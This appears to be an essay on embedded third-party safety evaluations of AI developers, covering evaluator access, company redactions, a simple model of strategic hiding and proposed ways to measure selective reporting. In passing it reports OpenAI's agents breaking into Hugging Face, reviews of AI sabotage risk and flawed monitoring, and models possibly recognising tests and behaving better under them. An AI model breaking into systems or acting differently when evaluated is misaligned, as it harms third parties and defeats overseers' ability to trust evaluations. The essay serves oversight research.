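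ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI says that the assessors publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and request delays. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's more detailed terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

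Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

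Anthropic makes the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and adds that there is no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For now, the companies also choose their own evaluators.

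Evaluators may also be unable to examine everything they receive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated on site for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's.

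### How redaction brings back silence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but they had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

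The private evidence also included a less reassuring version of something Anthropic had already published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was much like Grossman's seller writing "at least six" on a box of apples. A fully sceptical reader would have taken it to mean almost 2 and been close to the private estimate, while a more trusting reader might have guessed 1.5.

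A redaction is harder to interpret, because a company may remove a passage to protect a trade secret or to hide bad news. The earlier model of firms that may have no result also applies here. Suppose half of an evaluator's findings contain trade secrets that the company must remove, and the company can remove any of the others by claiming that they do too. If nobody can tell the difference, the company hides those without secrets when their quality is below 0.41 on the scale from 0 to 1.

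Now suppose the evaluator is allowed to publicly identify an unjustified redaction, does so with some probability, and never accuses the company wrongly. When it identifies one, readers know that the redacted finding was bad.

| Chance that the evaluator exposes an unjustified redaction | The company hides findings of quality below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

The right to comment on redactions can therefore matter almost as much as the right to publish. In some cases, evaluators have only recently gained the right to comment. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6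 Sol. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An evaluator can also reassure readers that a redaction hides nothing important. Sato, who worked on METR's report on GPT-5, listed what METR had removed and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes a similar statement about evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, except where it notes otherwise. Such reassurance works only if the evaluator has seen the missing text. For its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out.

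Evaluators can't comment on evidence a company never shows them. If OpenAI keeps an assessor away from a worried employee, the final report may contain no redaction for anyone to question. Limits on access could therefore hide more than redactions do, and readers need to know about both. METR has said its reports on Anthropic will describe the limits on its access.

Some secrecy would remain under almost any arrangement. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured publishing the broad findings and sharing the details with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for firms that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, since firms may otherwise have strong reasons to hide the danger.

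### Evidence that would settle the question

Selective reporting would be simplest to measure if developers registered each safety test with an outside body before running it. Researchers could then compare published and unpublished results. If the unpublished results were no worse on average, customers could largely trust the published ones.

Redacted evidence also needs to be compared with the evidence that was published. Most commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a few years, so developers could agree to release redacted passages after, say, two years. Readers could then see whether the redacted evidence was worse and judge later redactions accordingly.

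Evaluators could check whether models behave better under test by building tests that closely imitate a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If a model failed much more often in real use than in these tests, it would probably be recognising the tests.

Finding out whether rivals believe each other's disclosures would require an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum could send its members warnings and attach the materials needed to reproduce the problem to a random half of the warnings. Safety staff at each company would estimate how serious the danger was before and after reading each warning. If the warnings changed their estimates only when staff could reproduce the problem, developers would have good reason to share their tests along with the results.
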